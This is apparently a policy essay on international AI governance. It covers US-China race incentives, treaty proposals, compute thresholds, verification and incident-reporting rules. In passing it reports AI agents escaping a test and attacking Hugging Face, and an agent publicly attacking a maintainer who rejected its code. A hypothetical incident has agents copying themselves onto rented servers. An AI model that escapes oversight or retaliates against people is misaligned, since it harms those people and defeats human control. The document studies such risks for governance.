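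Sharing safety methods may be harder than this suggests. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technologies required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A method that makes AI more controllable may also make it more useful to a rival's armed forces. Hatz also reports a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase overall risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

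Experts also disagree about how large the danger is. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers in a 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That justifies concern, but a government could still find advisers who are less worried. Governments could measure the Chernobyl accident, whereas people can read the AI incidents of 2026 either as warnings or as evidence that companies can contain their mistakes.

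The harm may also be unequal. A cyberattack would do the most damage in countries whose power stations and waterworks run old software that may go unpatched for years. A smaller accident might mainly hurt the country where it happened, as Fukushima did. Only a very large loss of control over AI would clearly threaten both rivals, and neither has experienced one.

### If leaders think winning will make them safe

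Leaders may accept that AI is dangerous and still believe their own side can control it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead over China, partly so that it could use some of that lead to spend more time on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China will not attack first and Washington will choose to slow down for safety.

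In the earlier example of a shared hazard, each state lost 4 points for every programme that raced. That is the average loss if each racing programme has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that takes 40 points from each state. Suppose a state's leaders wrongly believe that only their rival's programme can have an accident.

| What the two states do | Actual value to this state | Value its leaders expect |
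|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 8 | 8 |
| This state races, the other restrains | 6 | 10 |
| Both race | −2 | 2 |
| This state restrains, the other races | −4 | −4 |

If governments see the risk accurately, mutual restraint is stable, as before. But a government that holds the false belief will think racing is better whatever its rival does. If both hold it, both race, and each expects a payoff of 2 but gets −2, although joint restraint would have given them 8.

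Racing alone looks better than joint restraint once the leaders put their own risk of an accident below 5 per cent, half the true figure, so they can prefer it without thinking their programme is perfectly safe. One overconfident government is enough to start a race, because the other does better by racing too once it expects its rival to race.

Fear of defeat makes leaders accept even more risk. In this example, a state whose rival is already racing is better off racing if its own accident risk is below 15 per cent. If its leaders valued being left behind at −10 instead of 0, they would accept a risk of up to 40 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for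 an acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere during the wartime bomb project.

Even an unreliable threat of sabotage could restore the incentive for restraint. If a state whose project is sabotaged gets 0, the 32 per cent chance of sabotage in the earlier example would cut the expected value of racing alone from 10 to 6.8, less than the 8 from joint restraint. MAIM is weakest against leaders who expect the most from winning. If they valued victory at 20, racing alone would still be worth 13.6 to them, and the threat would fail.

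### What American and Chinese leaders say

President Trump came close to expressing that belief in September 2026, when Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China. His promise of guardrails in November and Bessent's talk of shared risks fit with this if Washington sees accidents as a problem to manage while it tries to win. But the government has not raced consistently. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

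Xi's calls for coordination on AI safety are consistent with Rendall and colleagues' finding that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual, and think that using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the most powerful model. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let American companies go first and then copy their advances.

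Public statements are weak evidence of what either government privately believes. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons while expanding its own programme. China also has an interest in presenting itself as the more responsible power. It would be more convincing if a government shared useful safety methods or voluntarily delayed a valuable project, because it would be giving something up.

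Rendall and colleagues warn that talk from Washington of an AI race could persuade Chinese leaders to join one, even if they are not racing now.

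## Designing an AI regime before a crisis

Limits on AI would require much more agreement than the incident channel between the United States and China did. Supporters of an international regime disagree about how much of it governments can build before a crisis, and some experts think the popular models for it are the wrong ones.

### Bind now, prepare, or adapt existing rules

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They want binding limits as soon as possible because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. Once a company has trained a dangerous system, governments have to control who runs it as well as limit training.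 Waiting also lets AI chips spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House start from the same lack of political will but draw a different conclusion. They think binding limits on the most capable AI are close to impossible for now. The US government prefers to shield its industry from regulation, and the Chinese government cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers advise governments to draft treaties now and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who bears the costs, until a crisis has changed the politics. They recommend agreeing beforehand on a treaty's scope, its main duties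 and how to deal with violations, and writing it in separate parts so that governments can use whichever parts suit the crisis.

Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming substitutes for CFCs. The United States led the drafting of a complete text years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. No sudden disaster changed those governments' minds, so the example is better evidence for preparing a text than for relying on a crisis.

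In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the nuclear model behind many of these proposals. Nuclear technology has a few main uses, while AI has uses in almost every industry. A bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. Chips are AI's closest equivalent, but smugglers have reportedly taken advanced ones into China, and better algorithms reduce the number that developers need. Even one crude bomb changes a country's position, whereas AI's military value grows gradually. Superintelligence might be an exception, but Horowitz and Kahn call it an ambiguous and unproven concept.

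They would rather adapt the bodies that already regulate AI's uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and write AI standards for each field. This approach suits a faulty medical tool or autopilot, but is less suited to the attack on Hugging Face because no single industry's regulator is responsible for agents that escape from a test.

Defenders of the nuclear model reply that AI is physical too. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, point out that computing takes energy, space and equipment. They admire the IAEA mainly because it combines technical skill with political independence. In 2003 its head told the Security Council, against American wishes, that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Backovsky and Bryson accept that an AI regime cannot take 12 years to set up, as the IAEA did.

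In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) adds that AI chips have fewer makers than nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies. Horowitz and Kahn think this concentration is temporary. If they are right, that is a reason to build hardware controls soon and not to depend on them for long.

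A compromise is possible because AI includes many different systems. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that a broad international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can control. Low-risk AI could be governed more loosely, as the internet is.

### Maas, Chesterman and the missing architect

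Some rules for AI already exist, but they are scattered. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states belonged to none. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) that governments can still shape this fragmented system. He rejects the view that AI is too uncertain, or its development too inevitable, for today's choices to matter. Overlapping institutions can try different rules and learn from each other. Maas doubts that states can usefully ban particular AI techniques, because those techniques also have harmless uses. He would focus instead on what AI systems can do.

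In his review of the book, Chesterman objects to its frequent appeals to what "we" should do. He counts more than 400 uses of the word but no mention of an architect. Governments control markets, chip exports and the law, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast to build it and when to release it. These groups have different incentives and no common plan.

Government control can also be short-lived. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on advanced chips. Chesterman's objection means that a proposal has to explain why the American and Chinese governments, and the companies, would go along with it. The objection doesn't refute Maas, who offers tools for designing institutions rather than a single blueprint.

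### A duty to report incidents

The notification convention adopted after Chernobyl let the country that had an accident judge whether it was serious enough to report. An AI convention could reduce this discretion by defining more precisely which incidents countries must report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases.

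Under these criteria, three kinds of event go straight to international coordination even if nobody has been hurt: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. The idea comes from the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. To qualify, other incidents must usually be severe and hard to contain within one country. A near-miss that reveals a flaw in other systems leads to an alert so that countries can share information.

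Five of the ten cases called for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on several countries, which called for an immediate response. The case of an AI agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code called only for an alert. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to a small sample, so the exercise is better at exposing gaps than at proving that the criteria work.

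Existing law on reporting AI incidents has several gaps. Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, companies mostly have to report an incident only after it causes harm. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, and the developer may never learn of that harm. They found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near-misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) now includes near-misses among its criteria for judging national reporting systems.

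Many countries do not require anyone to report serious AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on serious incidents, and 78 of them record that no rule exists. Australia, whose government learned late that an agent had entered its Medicare portal, has 45 provisions on general-purpose AI but only two on reporting incidents.

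Better reporting triggers would still miss harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. No single event would trigger a reporting deadline. Gomez and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses, but companies would first have to measure the same things in the same way.

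### A technical body and a framework convention

In 1986 the IAEA had staff who could draft a convention and experts whom both blocs accepted, but AI has no equivalent body. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving a formal role in crises to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Teams from several institutes could investigate an incident together, and these joint investigations could start among countries that already trust each other.

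Starting with allies would be faster, but it would leave out China, whose confidence matters most in a dispute with the United States. The institutes also depend on their governments. By 2025 the American and British ones had new names, and that year's summit replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. A body with its own staff and budget might be more stable. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its Board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and elects the rest with geography in mind. An AI body could also guarantee seats for the leading powers without excluding everyone else.

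A framework convention would help if governments wanted to cooperate on AI but disagreed about limits, as they did on ozone in 1985. AI already has one such treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which states began signing in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. A convention on dangerous AI would need to impose other duties, such as keeping a contact point, reporting incidents and meeting regularly to consider protocols, though useful protocols might not follow.

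### Thresholds and computing hardware

Thresholds agreed in advance, like those for large banks, could save governments from negotiating a response during a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest "red lines", such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon, that would trigger prepared procedures.

A threshold can also apply before anything goes wrong. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose pausing training that exceeds a certain amount of computing. They prefer a computing threshold to tests for dangerous abilities because regulators can apply it before a system exists, and tests may miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

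The computing needed to train a dangerous system keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A fixed limit of 10²⁵ operations would prohibit the system now and allow it later. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the limit regularly. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update the Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval.

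Limits on computing are useful only if other countries can check them. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could look for data centres much as countries used satellites to look for missile silos. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, inspectors similarly stayed at certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

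Inspectors who count a data centre's chips would also need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is being used for undeclared training. The auditor learns nothing about the work itself, which could reduce the security risk of inspection that troubled arms negotiators. Chips that report on their own use would also help, but they are not yet available at scale, and their owners might tamper with them.

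Governments would also have to choose the inspectors, who could come from a national or an international agency (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that the choice affects the security risk and whether governments will accept the arrangement. A government would probably trust its own inspectors most, but its rival would have the most reason to keep them out.

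### Two proposals from 2025

In March 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let AI development continue under supervision and stop it if the risks became unacceptable. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted that November would stop dangerous development first and leave the decision about when to resume it for later.

| | Scher and colleagues | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
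|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and approval needed from 10²² | Audits of models and developers above a threshold |
| Who decides | A council that starts with the United States and China | A network of AI safety institutes |
| How parties check | They locate existing chips, track new ones, inspect data centres and interview researchers | They oversee the chip supply chain, require reports from cloud companies and may allow international inspections |
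| What would stop development | The treaty itself | An audit that finds unacceptable risk |

The ban at 10²⁴ operations is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many to train. Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the level that needs approval and about two years to reach the banned level. A small secret site could therefore break the approval rule much more easily than the ban. Better algorithms would let such a site do more with the same chips, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

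The conditional treaty requires less at the start, so governments should find it easier to accept. But an audit can stop a project only if it detects the danger, and Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that tests can do this reliably. Scher and colleagues avoid relying on tests by asking the United States and China to stop before either has suffered serious harm. Their plan begins with a search for every large collection of chips. Moscow objected to a similar survey of its uranium under the Baruch Plan, though under this plan both powers would have to reveal what they had.

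Neither treaty would work for long if important countries stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone else caught up. Belfield proposes offering access to chips as the incentive to join. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI rules. This resembles the bargain in the NPT, but the incentive would be weaker for a country that learned to make the chips itself.

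### One incident, step by step

Suppose that the United States, China and 30 other countries have joined a framework convention with a protocol on loss of control over AI. While an American company is testing AI agents for hacking skills, some of the agents copy themselves onto rented servers in another member country, but they harm nobody. The protocol requires members to suspend similar tests for 30 days unless three-quarters of a council votes against the suspension. The OPCW has a similar rule for challenge inspections.

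| Day and step | What should happen | How a company or state could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3: detection | The company traces strange network traffic to its agents | It monitors too little, or dismisses the traffic as an ordinary fault |
| Day 4: threshold | Loss of control requires a report, even without harm | The company claims it could have stopped the agents at any time |
| Day 5: notification | The US government alerts the other members and the technical body | It keeps quiet to protect secrets or avoid embarrassment |
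| Days 6 to 15: investigation | Experts from several countries examine the logs and servers | The company withholds its model, or either government keeps the experts out |
| Day 16: protocol | Members suspend similar tests for 30 days | Governments vote the suspension down, ignore it or exempt military work |

If each of the five steps works 80 per cent of the time, the whole process works about 33 per cent of the time. Raising one step to 95 per cent increases that to only about 39 per cent, while raising all five increases it to 77 per cent. A well-designed threshold therefore achieves little if companies do not detect failures or governments do not pass on the reports.

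Some of these steps are easier to protect than others. The owner of the rented servers could also have a duty to report, so that the AI company was not the only source. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Under the voting rule, a few reluctant governments cannot block the suspension by withholding consent. The investigation is harder to protect, because no treaty can force a powerful state to admit experts, but investigators could still publish what they learned from the second country's servers.

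### Objections to building early

Governments that act early may regulate the wrong thing. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is difficult to change. Chesterman gives examples of regulating too early and too late. Read literally, an American computer crime law of 1984 made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail. Governments left social media largely alone for two decades.

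Regular revision limits the harm from early mistakes, as the Montreal Protocol showed. Collingridge's dilemma also applies less to some rules than to others. A duty to report incidents gives governments the knowledge they lack and is easy to change. A fixed limit on computing is more likely to become outdated, and a long ban on research would needlessly delay useful work if the danger turned out to be small.

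If governments wait for a crisis, they may write rules in fear and haste, and large companies may help write rules that suit them. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises have often produced bad governance. They recommend that emergency powers start only under conditions set in advance and stay subject to the courts, and that officials practise with simulated crises. Drafting rules in advance reduces the haste, but the rules may still favour whoever had the time and money to draft them. Countries without large AI companies would need a part in the drafting as well as in the crisis response.

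Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a crisis mainly because the first real one might be one from which nobody recovers. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Preparing a treaty to use after such an event would not help, because nobody would be left to use it. Triggers that work before any harm occurs would help if smaller failures came first, as they did in 2026, but there is no guarantee that they will. A halt also has serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI and that governments could abuse its monitoring of researchers.

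All of these plans also depend on information that private companies hold. Gomez and colleagues find that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger early and have the least incentive to report it. Legal duties can change this incentive, especially if an honest report does not count as admitting fault. Aviation investigators already examine near-misses without assigning blame. Whistleblowers, cloud companies and outside researchers can provide other evidence, but if a company tests a model only on its own computers, it may still be the only one that sees a problem.

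### The position in late 2026

The United Nations could host discussions of AI but had no power to control it. In 2024, states agreed to create an International Scientific Panel, which first met in July 2026, and to hold a series of global dialogues on policy. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest using the dialogues to discuss draft treaties informally. In the same agreement, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

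The European Union had gone further, with a binding AI Act and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that sets deadlines for companies to report incidents. Companies have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. However, the EU postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

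By then, the heads of some AI companies were asking for a slower pace. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Three days before Amodei's piece, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

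Evaluators inside a company could help outsiders learn of a failure sooner, if they were free to report it. Coordinating the pace of AI development is harder, because each company would need to know that its rivals had also slowed down. Competition law might also forbid companies to agree on a pace without government permission. The accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed at the White House on 29 September cannot require any of them to slow down.
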